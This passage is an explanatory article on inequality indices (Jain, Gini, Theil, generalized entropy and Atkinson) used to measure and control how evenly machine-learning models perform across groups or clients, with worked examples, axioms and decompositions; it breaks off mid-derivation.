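# Inequality indices as controls in model training: Jain, Gini, Theil and Atkinson

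## What are inequality indices, and why use one while training a model?

An inequality index is a formula that turns a list of amounts into one number for how unequal the amounts are. Economists mostly apply these indices to incomes, to compare countries or years. The Gini coefficient is the best known, and the Theil and Atkinson indices measure inequality with different formulas. Jain's fairness index comes from computer networking, where the amounts are shares of bandwidth or processing time. Machine-learning researchers now compute all of these on a model's results, such as its accuracy for each group of users, and some use the number to adjust training as it runs.

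An inequality index is useful during training because an average can hide large differences in accuracy. *FedGA* (Liu, 2025) trained a simple classifier on artificial data spread over separate clients. The standard training method reached an average accuracy of 64.48% across clients, but accuracy was 0.00% for the worst-served tenth of clients and 100% for the best-served tenth. The data were designed to differ from client to client, so this gap is probably wider than most. On CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs that Liu divided unevenly among clients, accuracy for the worst-served tenth was 30.64%.

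*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of a hypothetical classifier that decides on ten people in three groups. It gets six of the ten right, and its accuracies for the three groups are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.75. A list like this, with one number per group, client or example, is an *outcome vector*, the input to an inequality index.

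### Some training vocabulary

A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *loss* measures how badly the model does on the training data. The simplest loss counts wrong predictions, but in practice training uses a smoother substitute. A *gradient step* is one small change to the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and training consists of many such steps. Because the usual loss is an average over examples, a group with few examples has little effect on it. A *validation set* is data that researchers keep out of the gradient steps and use to check the model during training.

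A *group* is a subset of the data or the users whose results researchers measure separately, such as speakers of one language or patients over seventy.

*Federated learning* trains one shared model on data that stay with their owners, called *clients*, such as phones or hospitals. Liu describes the process as repeated rounds. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, which train it further on their own data and send back their updated versions. The server then combines these versions into a new shared model. It usually weights each client's version by how much data the client holds, so a client with little or unusual data can end up with a model that fits the other clients' data better than its own.

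Language models also learn from *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The model gives each response a reward, which is a score for quality. The *preference margin* is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. It is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher.

### Where the four indices come from

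The Gini coefficient is named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, and papers usually date it to 1912. *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012) also gives that date, and counts thirteen formulations in the book Gini published that year. *The Gini coefficient* (Pellegrino, 2024) credits the 1912 book with the mean difference, which is the average gap between two members of a population, and says Gini turned it into a measure of concentration in 1914. It credits today's formula to Gaetano Pietra, who derived it in 1915 from the Lorenz curve, a graph of the share of all income that goes to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on.

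Both versions are still in use. Gini's version of 1914 can reach 1, while Pietra's has a maximum of (n − 1)/n for n members. Liu computes Gini's version on client accuracies. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026), which presents several indices side by side, gives Pietra's. With four clients, Gini's version is a third higher on the same data, so comparing figures between papers requires knowing which version each one used.

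The econometrician Henri Theil based his 1967 index on Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how surprising messages are. Kanbur (2024), in *Shannon-Theil-Rawls*, explains the connection with a thought experiment. Suppose we draw one dollar at random from all the income in a population and ask whose it was. If everyone earns the same, it could be anyone's, but if one person earns nearly everything, the answer is unsurprising and the Theil index is high. Cowell (2003), in *Theil, inequality and the structure of income distribution*, shows that Theil's idea leads to a very general class of measures. Speicher and colleagues use one such family, the generalized entropy indices, which include Theil's index as a special case.

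The British economist Anthony Atkinson defined inequality in his 1970 paper as the social welfare that a population loses because its incomes are uneven, according to a summary by LIS (2017), a data centre for research on incomes. The size of the loss depends on how much one cares about the people at the bottom, which Atkinson made a parameter for the user to set. He drew on Hugh Dalton, who had argued in 1920 that economists should care about a distribution's effects on welfare rather than the distribution itself. Gini had objected at the time that the Italian methods measured incomes and were never meant to measure welfare. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) side with Atkinson in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, arguing that no measure of inequality is purely objective because each has some view of what matters built into it. They add that later economists found a welfare justification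 for the Gini coefficient as well. Anyone who computes an index on a model's accuracies adopts such a view, knowingly or not.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe, engineers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, proposed Jain's index in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* (1984) to measure how evenly a shared computer system treats its users. Some of their colleagues only classified systems as fair or unfair. Others used the variance, which depends on the unit. If three users receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars, the variance is 4, but in cents it is 40,000. The ratio of the smallest share to the largest avoids this problem, but it stays at 1/5 when the middle user's share rises from 3 dollars to 4. Jain's index always lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means equal shares. If ten out of 100 people get 2 dollars each and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.10, the fraction of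 people who got anything.

### Reporting, triggering and optimizing

Researchers put these numbers to three quite different uses.

One use of an inequality index is to describe a finished model after training. Speicher and colleagues use a generalized entropy index to score their toy classifier and a rival on the same ten people. Theirs scores 0.2 and the rival scores 0.3, so the rival is more unequal. They argue that because several well-known fairness conditions cannot all hold at once, a designer often has to choose the least unfair of several unfair models. That choice requires a graded measure, since a test that only returns "fair" or "unfair" cannot rank the unfair ones.

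An index can also drive a switching rule, which changes the training procedure when the index crosses a threshold. Liu's method tracks the Gini coefficient of the clients' validation accuracies from round to round. Once the coefficient has nearly stopped falling, the server starts giving more weight to the clients with low accuracy. The method is attractive partly because it adds almost no traffic. Each client sends one extra four-byte number per round, compared with about 99 megabytes of traffic for the larger of the two image models in the experiments.

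The most ambitious use is to make the index part of the training objective. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the ordinary loss, such as a multiple of the Gini coefficient of the groups' losses, and minimize the sum by gradient descent.

A misleading index can do more harm the more directly it controls training. In a report, it misinforms readers but leaves the model unchanged, whereas as a trigger it changes the training procedure at the wrong moment. When the index is itself optimized, training will lower it in whatever way is easiest, which may not be the way the designer intended. Speicher and colleagues tested existing learning methods that reduce unfairness *between* groups and found that these could increase inequality *within* groups, sometimes by enough to leave the whole population more unequal than ordinary training did. Those methods did not target an inequality index, but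 the same thing could happen with a method that targets an index computed only on group averages.

### From incomes to accuracies

The formulas accept any list of non-negative numbers, including accuracies. But economists designed three of them for incomes, which behave differently from accuracies.

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, whereas incomes have no upper limit, so an inequality index computed on accuracies has a narrow range. Jain, Chiu and Hawe proved that if the largest amount is at most K times the smallest, their index cannot fall below 4K/(K + 1)². If a yes-or-no classifier does at least as well as a coin toss for every group, its accuracies all lie between 0.5 and 1. K is then at most 2, and the worst possible value of Jain's index is 8/9, or about 0.89, even though that looks like a good score. With incomes, where the richest may well earn a thousand times as much as the poorest, the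 lower limit is about 0.004.

Because accuracy has a maximum of 1, it can also be expressed as an error rate. If the same model has accuracies of 0.98 and 0.96, its error rates are 0.02 and 0.04. The accuracies are almost equal, but one error rate is double the other.

Accuracy also can't be transferred from one group to another. A government can tax one household and pay the money to its neighbour, and much of the theory of inequality rests on transfers like this. Atkinson's main result, as Aaberge and colleagues explain it, concerns which distributions can be reached from others by moving income from richer people to poorer ones. A developer can give a group's examples more weight and retrain the model, but then has to check how accuracy changed for every group. The group may gain a lot or a little, and the others may lose, stay the same or gain too.

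The difference that matters most for training, though, is that total accuracy isn't fixed. When people divide 20 dollars, whatever one person gives up goes to someone else, so a transfer from the top to the bottom always leaves someone at the bottom better off. Training can raise total accuracy. In Liu's artificial data, q-FedAvg, a method that gives more weight to clients with a high loss, raised the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients from 0% to about 33% and the average from 64% to 81%. But training can also lower the total, which can lead to what philosophers call levelling down. If two groups have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, and training lowers the first to 0.6, every index in this family will show perfect equality, though neither group has gained anything.

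Preference margins and rewards are often negative, whereas incomes seldom are and accuracies never are. Jain, Chiu and Hawe say that their index has no meaning for quantities that can fall below zero, and Speicher and colleagues note the same limit for many of the economists' measures. Anyone applying an index to margins must first shift or transform them, and the choice of transformation will affect the result.

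### What "fairness" means here

Papers in this field tend to describe their results in terms of "fairness", nearly always in the sense of evenness. Liu, following earlier work on federated learning, counts one model as fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across clients. Evenness is worth measuring, but fairness has other meanings. Mendez and Kampik argue that it has no universal definition, and distinguish equality, where everyone receives the same, from equity, where everyone receives at least what they need. Their example is Australia's child care subsidy. Split equally, the budget would give each family about 1,275 Australian dollars a month. The actual scheme pays a family with one child up to 1,543 dollars if its income is low, and nothing if it earns more than 533,280 a year. An inequality index would show that these payments are far from equal, but few people would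 object to the scheme for that reason.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe dealt with the difficulty by having the user of the index first choose the quantity that ought to be equal, then apply the formula to it. If one of two customers pays twice as much as the other, the quantity to equalize is the amount received divided by the amount due, and the index reaches 1 when the customer who pays more has two-thirds of the resource.

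Every model involves the same choice of what to measure. The toy classifier from the beginning, with accuracies of 1.00, 0.25 and 0.75, gives a positive prediction for exactly half the people in each of its three groups. If these people are applying for loans and a positive prediction means approval, every index shows perfect equality in approval rates but inequality in accuracy.

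## How is each index calculated, and how are they related?

Suppose a classifier serves five groups of users. Its accuracy is 0.9 for four of them and 0.5 for the fifth, so the outcome vector is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5). The accuracies add up to 4.1, and their mean is 0.82. In the formulas below, n is the number of outcomes, x stands for each outcome in turn, μ is the mean, and Σ is a sum over all outcomes.

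### Jain's index and the coefficient of variation

Jain's index is the squared sum of the outcomes divided by n times the sum of their squares:

J = (Σx)² / (n · Σx²)

In the example, the square of the sum is 4.1² = 16.81, and the sum of the squares is 4 × 0.81 + 0.25 = 3.49. So J = 16.81 / (5 × 3.49) = 0.963.

J runs from 1/n, when one group has everything, to 1, when all are equal. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, point out that J can be read as the fraction who got something only if they all got the same amount. In one of their cases, a system recommends six of ten items, yet J is 0.476. (Six items recommended 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times give that value.) Reading J this way for the five groups would mean that the classifier serves 96% of them, which poorly describes a model that fails one group half the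 time. The range of possible values is a more useful guide. If all accuracies lie between 0.5 and 1, J cannot fall below about 0.89, so 0.963 is about a third of the way from perfect equality to the worst case.

Jain's index is also a disguised form of the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the formula by n². The top becomes μ² and the bottom becomes the mean of the squares. The variance σ² equals the mean of the squares minus μ², so the mean of the squares is μ² + σ². Therefore:

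J = μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + CV²)

In the example, the mean of the squares is 0.698 and μ² is 0.6724, so the variance is 0.0256, the standard deviation is 0.16 and the CV is 0.16 / 0.82 = 0.195. The squared CV is 0.038, so Jain's index is 1 / 1.038 = 0.963, as before. *Energy Justice and Equity* (Ren, Guan and colleagues, 2023), a review of how researchers measure fairness in energy supply, defines Jain's index as 1 / (1 + CV²).

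J depends on the square of the CV, so it changes little when outcomes are nearly equal. Doubling the CV from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers J only from 0.990 to 0.962. A threshold on J for a model with fairly even outcomes therefore needs two or three decimal places.

### The Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between two outcomes, divided by twice the mean:

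G = ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The double sum runs over all ordered pairs. Five groups make 25 such pairs, counting each group paired with itself. The eight pairs that combine the weak group with one of the other four each have a gap of 0.4, and the rest have none. The gaps add up to 3.2 and average 0.128. Dividing that average by twice the mean, 2 × 0.82, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.078. Two groups picked at random therefore differ on average by twice the coefficient, or about 16% of the mean.

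The Lorenz curve gives the same number. To draw it, we sort the groups from lowest to highest accuracy and add up their shares of the total accuracy. The weakest fifth of the groups has 0.5 / 4.1, or 12.2%, of the total. The weakest two-fifths have 34.1%, and the next points are 56.1%, 78.0% and 100%. If all groups were equal, the points would be 20%, 40% and so on, and the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. Here the area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under the curve is 0.461, so G = 0.039 / 0.5 = 0.078.

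Rampisela and colleagues use a third formula, which is quick to compute and shows how the coefficient weights the outcomes. It multiplies the j-th lowest of n outcomes by 2j − n − 1, adds up the results and divides the sum by n times the total of the outcomes. With five groups, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The sum is −2.0 − 1.8 + 0 + 1.8 + 3.6 = 1.6, and 1.6 / (5 × 4.1) is again 0.078. A group's accuracy therefore affects its weight only through its rank.

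All three calculations count each group's zero difference from itself, so they give Pietra's version of the coefficient (the n version). Gini's own version (the n − 1 version) leaves those pairs out and divides by n(n − 1) instead of n², which raises the result for the five groups to 0.098. When the outcomes are a small sample from a large population, including the zero differences makes the population look more equal than it is. If the five groups are all the groups there are, this reason for leaving them out doesn't apply. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021), a study of inequality estimates from small samples, credits the n − 1 adjustment to work by Jasso, Deltas and Davidson. *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (2025) also cites Deltas for the point that sample versions differ in bias.

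Liu uses the n − 1 version. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, report the n version alongside Jain's index for up to 64 simulated agents that learn to share a fishery. Rampisela and colleagues also start from the n version and give its conventional range as 0 to 1, but they warn that several measures in their field cannot reach the ends of their stated range. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis on the same family of measures, explains that without knowing the worst achievable score, nobody can tell how close a result is to it. The two versions are practically identical for a catalogue of thousands of items. With five groups, however, a switching rule that acts when the Gini coefficient exceeds 0.09 could act on the n − 1 version but not on the n version, for the same model and data.

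### Theil's index and the generalized entropy family

Theil's index compares each outcome with the mean and weights the logarithm of that ratio by the ratio itself:

T = (1/n) · Σ (x/μ) · ln(x/μ)

For each of the four strong groups, x/μ is 0.9 / 0.82 = 1.098, its natural logarithm is 0.093, and their product is 0.102. For the weak group, the ratio is 0.610, the logarithm is −0.495, and the product is −0.302. The five products sum to 0.107, and dividing by five gives T = 0.021.

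The Theil index is 0 when all outcomes are equal and reaches ln n (1.609 for five groups) when one member has everything. It equals ln n minus the Shannon entropy of the shares. In the thought experiment with the randomly drawn dollar, it measures how much less surprising the owner is, on average, than under equality. This meaning is exact but not intuitive, and few people could say whether 0.021 is a lot.

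Theil's index belongs to the generalized entropy family, which has a parameter α (alpha). Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, define it for every α from 0 upwards:

GE(α) = 1 / (n·α·(α − 1)) · Σ [(x/μ)^α − 1]

The formula divides by zero at α = 1 and α = 0, so the index is defined as the formula's limit at those two values. The limit is Theil's index at α = 1 and the mean log deviation, which is the average of ln(μ/x), at α = 0. The mean log deviation for the five groups is 0.024.

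At α = 2 the family meets Jain's index. The factor in front becomes 1/(2n), and the sum compares each squared outcome with the squared mean:

GE(2) = ½ · [(mean of x²)/μ² − 1] = ½ · [(μ² + σ²)/μ² − 1] = ½ · CV²

In the example, GE(2) is half of 0.038, or 0.019. Since J = 1 / (1 + 2·GE(2)), J falls whenever GE(2) rises, and the two always rank outcome vectors the same way. If a paper reports improvements in Jain's index, the CV and GE(2), these amount to a single finding. Jain's index and the Gini coefficient, which Danassis and colleagues report together, are a more informative pair because they can rank outcomes differently.

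Ren and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both state that low values of α make the index more sensitive to the bottom of the distribution and high values make it more sensitive to the top. Suppose two groups have nearly the same accuracy, and training closes part of the small gap between them without changing their average. GE(α) then falls by an amount proportional to x^(α − 2), where x is the groups' approximate accuracy. At α = 0 (the mean log deviation), closing a gap between groups near 0.3 lowers the index nine times as much as closing an equal gap near 0.9. At α = 1 (Theil's index), the ratio is three. At α = 2, which corresponds to Jain's index, equal gaps count equally wherever they occur, so Jain's index emphasizes the top only by comparison with the other two. Gaps among the best-served groups count for more than equal gaps at the bottom only when α is above 2.

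### The Atkinson index

The Atkinson index also has a parameter, the inequality aversion ε (epsilon). It starts by asking what accuracy, if every group had it, would be as good as the actual unequal list. Economists call this figure the equally distributed equivalent, and the index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean:

A(ε) = 1 − E/μ, where E = [(1/n) · Σ x^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

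At ε = 1 the expression for E is undefined, so E is defined as the geometric mean instead. For the five accuracies, this is the fifth root of their product, 0.800, so A(1) = 1 − 0.800 / 0.82 = 0.024. At ε = 2, E is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/x. The sum is 4 / 0.9 + 1 / 0.5 = 6.444, so E = 5 / 6.444 = 0.776 and A(2) = 0.054.

These figures are the easiest in the family to interpret. With an inequality aversion (ε) of 1, a model with an accuracy of 0.800 for every group would be as good as the actual model, whose mean is 0.82. With an ε of 2, a uniform accuracy of 0.776 would be as good. The index ranges from 0 to 1. Raising ε gives more weight to the lowest outcomes, and as ε approaches infinity only the lowest one counts. At any ε of 1 or more, a single group with zero accuracy raises the index to 1, regardless of the other groups' accuracies.

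Someone has to choose ε, because it expresses a preference. In *Fairness Through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) used the Atkinson index at LinkedIn to check whether new features widened the gap between active and inactive members. They chose ε by asking people how much of a total they would give up for more equality. In their example, a company expects a million sessions a week, 95% of them from half of its users. A product change could bring the split to 70/30 but would lower the total, and people are asked for the smallest total they would accept.

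The formula turns each answer into a value of ε. Someone who would go down to 900,000 sessions but no further has an ε of about 0.22. An ε of 1 means accepting as few as 476,000, and an ε of 2 means accepting as few as 226,000, so in this example even these moderate-looking values mean being willing to give up about half or three-quarters of all activity. With accuracies, the sacrifice is usually smaller because the outcomes are closer together, but the exercise is still a good way to check whether the ε in the code reflects a trade-off the developer would accept.

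The Atkinson index ranks outcome vectors in the same order as generalized entropy when α = 1 − ε, as Ren and colleagues note. At ε = 1, A(1) = 1 − e^(−GE(0)), so the mean log deviation of 0.0245 gives an Atkinson index of 0.0242. A positive ε corresponds to an α below 1, so no positive ε can reproduce the rankings of Theil's index (α = 1) or Jain's index (which ranks like α = 2). Lowering α from 2 or switching to Atkinson puts more weight on the bottom than Jain's index does.

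### Why the indices can rank two models differently

If one model's Lorenz curve lies above another's everywhere, all the indices here rank the first model as more equal, so their rankings can differ only if the curves cross. Suppose P is the classifier from the running example, and Q has accuracies of 0.94 for three groups and 0.64 for two. Both have a mean of 0.82. Q's weakest group has 15.6% of the total, against 12.2% in P, so Q's curve starts higher. But Q's two weakest groups together have 31.2%, against 34.1% in P, so Q's curve is lower at that point.

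| Index | P (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5) | Q (0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.64, 0.64) | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini (n version) | 0.078 | 0.088 | P |
| Jain | 0.963 | 0.969 | Q |
| Theil | 0.021 | 0.017 | Q |
| GE(2) | 0.019 | 0.016 | Q |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | Q |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.054 | 0.035 | Q |

The Gini coefficient ranks P and Q differently from the other indices because of its rank multipliers. Going from P to Q, the lowest accuracy rises by 0.14 and has a multiplier of −4, which lowers the weighted sum by 0.56. The second-lowest falls by 0.26 with a multiplier of −2, which raises the sum by 0.52. The small gains of the top groups raise it by another 0.24, so Q looks worse. The Atkinson index instead weights each outcome by how low it is, and one accuracy of 0.5 outweighs two at 0.64, so P looks worse. Which model is preferable depends on whether one badly served group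 is worse than two moderately served ones.

Ren and colleagues compare two communities of 100 people, each with 100 units of energy. In community A, 20 people get nothing and the other 80 share the energy equally. In community B, half the people share 25 units equally and the other half share 75 equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B, so A looks more equal even though a fifth of its people have no energy. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 reverses the ranking, with 1 for A and 0.134 for B. Jain's index is 0.8 for both.

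That tie is where the ranking reverses as α increases. At α = 1, generalized entropy is 0.223 for A and 0.131 for B, so A is more unequal. At α = 2, both score 0.125. At α = 3, A scores 0.094 and B scores 0.125, so B is more unequal, because the 1.5 units that each well-supplied person gets in B now have more effect on the index than the people in A who get nothing.

### How much alpha matters in practice

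These examples were constructed to make the indices disagree. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real systems in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, where they varied α in a study of recommender systems, which suggest products to users. They measured how evenly the systems spread exposure among providers, the companies whose products they recommend. An item gains exposure each time it appears in a user's top 20, and gains more at a higher position. A provider's exposure is the average over its items. The three datasets covered 42 game publishers on the platform Steam, 159 brands in Amazon's video-game category and 637 breweries on the review site BeerAdvocate.

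The team applied eight existing methods for evening out exposure to two standard recommenders, LightGCN and SASRec. They tuned every method to keep about 90% of the original recommender's ranking quality on validation data, so that none could look fairer just by losing more quality. Then they scored the results with α set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

The ranking of methods changed with α, though the method with the lowest inequality often stayed the same. On Steam and on the Amazon data, each recommender had the same lowest-inequality method at all four values of α. The order of the lower-ranked methods changed much more. On Steam with SASRec, 12 of the 28 pairs among the eight methods swapped order between α = 0 and α = 2. Seven of those swaps occurred in all five training runs and four more in four of the five, so chance explains few of them.

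On the Amazon data with LightGCN, a method called FOCF improved most measures but worsened GE(0), which gives the most weight to the least-exposed brands. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.918 to 0.894 and GE(2) roughly halved, from 13.1 to 6.6. GE(0) rose from 9.5 to 13.2, which a developer who tracked only the Gini coefficient would have missed.

Results at α = 0 need some caution, however, because they can depend on an arbitrary constant. The mean log deviation is infinite if any provider has zero exposure, so Li and colleagues added a trillionth of the mean to every provider's exposure. In one run on Steam, SASRec without any correction left 23 publishers with no exposure, and its GE(0) was 15.4. When the researchers added a millionth of the mean instead, the score for the same recommendations fell to 7.9. The change also reversed the order of two methods, FOCF and PMMF. Much of what GE(0)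 measures in these data is the number of providers with no exposure, multiplied by a figure that depends on the constant. This problem rarely arises with group accuracies, which are seldom zero, but it often arises with results for single examples, because a wrong prediction counts as zero.

The reversals on BeerAdvocate do not have this weakness, because some of them occur between values of α at which a zero does little harm. With SASRec, the method FairRec scored better than its rival ElasticRank at α = 0.5 (0.82 against 0.89) but worse at α = 1 (0.93 against 0.89). At α = 2 ElasticRank was clearly ahead, and its GE(2) of 1.56 converts to a Jain's index of about 0.24, against 0.20 for FairRec. The Gini coefficient favoured FairRec on the same recommendations, so a developer using it would have chosen a different method from one using Jain's index.

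## Which axioms do the indices satisfy, and what do those axioms commit you to?

When indices give different answers about which of two models is more equal, the formulas alone are not enough to decide which index to trust. Economists choose between indices using axioms, which are properties they think a measure of inequality should have. Each axiom, however harmless it looks, commits the user to a judgement, for example that two quite different outcome vectors are equally unequal. A few axioms together can rule out all but one family of formulas.

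### Six axioms

*Anonymity* means that an index doesn't depend on who has which outcome, so swapping the accuracies of two groups leaves it unchanged. *Scale invariance* means that multiplying every outcome by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged, and *replication invariance* means that copying the whole list of outcomes does too. *Continuity* means that a tiny change in an outcome can only cause a tiny change in the index.

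The *transfer principle* requires inequality to fall when some of an outcome moves from a better-off member to a worse-off one without reversing their order. For example, measured inequality must fall if accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.8 and 0.6. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a weak version, which allows inequality to stay the same but not to rise. The ratio of the smallest outcome to the largest, which ignores everyone in the middle, meets only the weak version.

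*Subgroup decomposability* applies when the members belong to groups, such as users who speak different languages. It requires overall inequality to equal the inequality between the groups' averages plus a weighted sum of the inequalities within the groups.

| Index | Anonymity | Scale invariance | Replication invariance | Transfer principle | Continuity | Subgroup decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
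| Jain | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | after conversion to GE(2) |
| Gini (n version) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gini (n − 1 version) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Theil | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalized entropy, α above 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Atkinson, ε above 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes, but weak if ε ≥ 1 and an outcome is 0 | yes | after conversion to GE(1 − ε) |

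Jain's index rises with equality, so the transfer principle requires the transfer to raise it. Atkinson's index is an exception when ε is 1 or more and one member has a value of zero, because the index is then fixed at 1 and transfers among the other members do not change it. The n − 1 version of the Gini coefficient fails replication invariance, and the failure is visible in small lists. This version is 0.098 for the five groups in the running example and 0.087 for two copies of them.

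Jain's index and the Atkinson index do not split into a sum, but the overall value of either can be computed from only the size, mean and index value of each group. The Gini coefficient does not have this property. In *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, Shorrocks (1984) proved that every index that has it is a transformation of one that does split into a sum.

Suppose a hospital network has three clinics in the north and one in the south, and is comparing two versions of a model. Both have an accuracy of 0.6 in the south. In the north, the first version has accuracies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, and the second has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. Both versions therefore have a mean accuracy of 0.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0.133 in the north, but the coefficient for all four clinics is 0.107 with the first version and 0.131 with the second. The Gini coefficient weights clinics by rank, and including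 the southern clinic changes the northern clinics' ranks differently in each version. Jain's index is the same for both versions, at 0.926 for the north and 0.942 for all four clinics.

### Two routes from axioms to formulas

Decomposability is a powerful requirement. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived every index that satisfies it under fairly weak further conditions. Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, sets out the main steps. Decomposability forces the index into the form

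I = (1/θ) · Σ [f(x) − f(μ)]

where θ depends only on the mean and the number of members, and f is a convex function of a single outcome. The convexity of f is what makes transfers lower the index. Scale invariance then leaves three possibilities for f, apart from terms that cancel out: a power of x, −ln x and x · ln x. These produce the generalized entropy indices, with the mean log deviation and Theil's index as the two logarithmic cases.

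Speicher and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using generalized entropy, but they describe generalized entropy as the only differentiable family with replication and scale invariance. They omit decomposability, and without it the claim is false, because the Atkinson index is also differentiable for positive outcomes and has both properties.

Network engineers took a different route to almost the same place. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, started from five axioms about how to share a resource. One is continuity and another, homogeneity, amounts to scale invariance. A third, partition, links the fairness of a whole system to the fairness of its parts, much as decomposability does. The other two concern how fairness values behave as equal users are added, and require an equal split between two users to be at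 least as fair as giving one of them everything. With S for the total of the outcomes, the resulting family is:

f_β(x) = sign(1 − β) · [Σ (x/S)^(1 − β)]^(1/β)

The sign factor is 1 when β is below 1 and −1 when β is above it, so that higher values always mean more equality. Setting β = −1 makes the inner exponent 2 and the outer exponent −1:

f₋₁(x) = 1 / Σ (x/S)² = (Σx)² / Σx² = nJ

For the five groups, four with an accuracy of 0.9 and one with 0.5, nJ is 4.82, as if the classifier served 4.82 groups equally well and the rest not at all. Duplicating every group raises nJ to 9.63, so a threshold on nJ has to change with the number of groups. Researchers have since used this family in training reward models.

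Rewriting the formula with x/μ in place of x/S shows that f_β ranks lists of equal length in the same order as GE(1 − β), except at β = 1, where the formula breaks down. Both fields assumed scale invariance and a rule for combining subgroups, which makes their agreement less impressive.

Neither route determines the parameter. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, asks whether (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1) is more unequal. The second requires moving a larger share of the total to reach equality, but Wei finds something especially bad about the first, where one person bears the whole disadvantage. The Atkinson index ranks the second as more unequal when ε is below 2 and the first when ε is above 2. At ε = 2, both score 0.603. Since the index is scale-invariant, the same holds for accuracies of (1, 1, 1, 0.1) and (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

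### Inequality between groups and within them

With n_g members and a mean of μ_g in group g, a generalized entropy index splits like this:

GE(α) = Σ (n_g/n) · (μ_g/μ)^α · GE_g(α) + GE_between(α)

GE_g is the index computed inside group g. GE_between is what the index would be if every member received their own group's mean.

Speicher and colleagues use a toy classifier that makes decisions about ten people in three groups. Each person gets a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved positive decision and 0 for being denied a deserved one. The benefits in the three groups are (1, 1), (1, 0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 0). Over all ten people, the mean benefit is 1 and the mean squared benefit is 1.4, so GE(2) = ½ · (1.4 − 1) = 0.2.

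The group means are 1, 1.25 and 0.75. The between-group part, calculated by giving everyone their group's mean, is 0.025. The first group has no internal inequality. The second has a GE(2) of 0.22 and a weight of 0.4 × 1.25² = 0.625, so it contributes 0.1375. The third has a GE(2) of 0.167 and a weight of 0.225, so it contributes 0.0375. The total is 0.2, of which seven-eighths is within groups.

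The weights in this example sum to 1.05. *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures* (Bourguignon, 1979) defined the within-group part as a weighted average, which requires weights that sum to 1. Jin and colleagues note that the weights do so only at α = 0 and α = 1. At α = 0, each group's weight is its share of the population. At α = 2, raising a group's mean benefit relative to the others also gives its internal inequality more weight.

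Speicher and colleagues then measured both parts on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,786 criminal defendants used to predict who will commit another crime within two years. Three standard classifiers had accuracies of 65% to 67% and a GE(2) of 0.134 to 0.151. Very little of the inequality was between groups. When they varied the cutoff for one of the classifiers, a logistic regression, overall inequality peaked near 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and gender peaked at 0.01.

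Next they tried reducing only the between-group part, using an existing method that narrows the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. A false negative here is someone the model predicted would reoffend but who did not. They trained 21 logistic regressions, varying the constraint factor from 1 (no constraint) to 0 (the tightest possible). As the between-group part fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Overall inequality rose as the factor fell from 0.8 to 0.6, and at some settings it was higher than with no constraint.

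Part of this follows from logic. Suppose one model has the lowest overall inequality among those that are accurate enough. If another of these models has a smaller between-group part, its within-group part must be larger by at least as much, or its overall inequality would be lower still. This holds for any decomposable index, but it only compares a model with the one that has the lowest overall inequality. The evidence that equalizing groups can be worse than doing nothing is empirical, and this experiment found it only over part of the range, with one method and one dataset.

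### Judging level and equality together

An inequality index leaves out the average outcome, but the welfare measure behind Atkinson's index includes it. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that Atkinson imagined an independent judge who puts a value on whole distributions.

Suppose the judge adds up a value u(x) for each person, where u rises with x but ever more slowly. Atkinson also assumed that the trade-off between two people depends only on the ratio of their incomes, so u′(x)/u′(y) = u′(tx)/u′(ty) for every positive t. Fine derives the consequence. Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

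x · u″(x)/u′(x) = y · u″(y)/u′(y)

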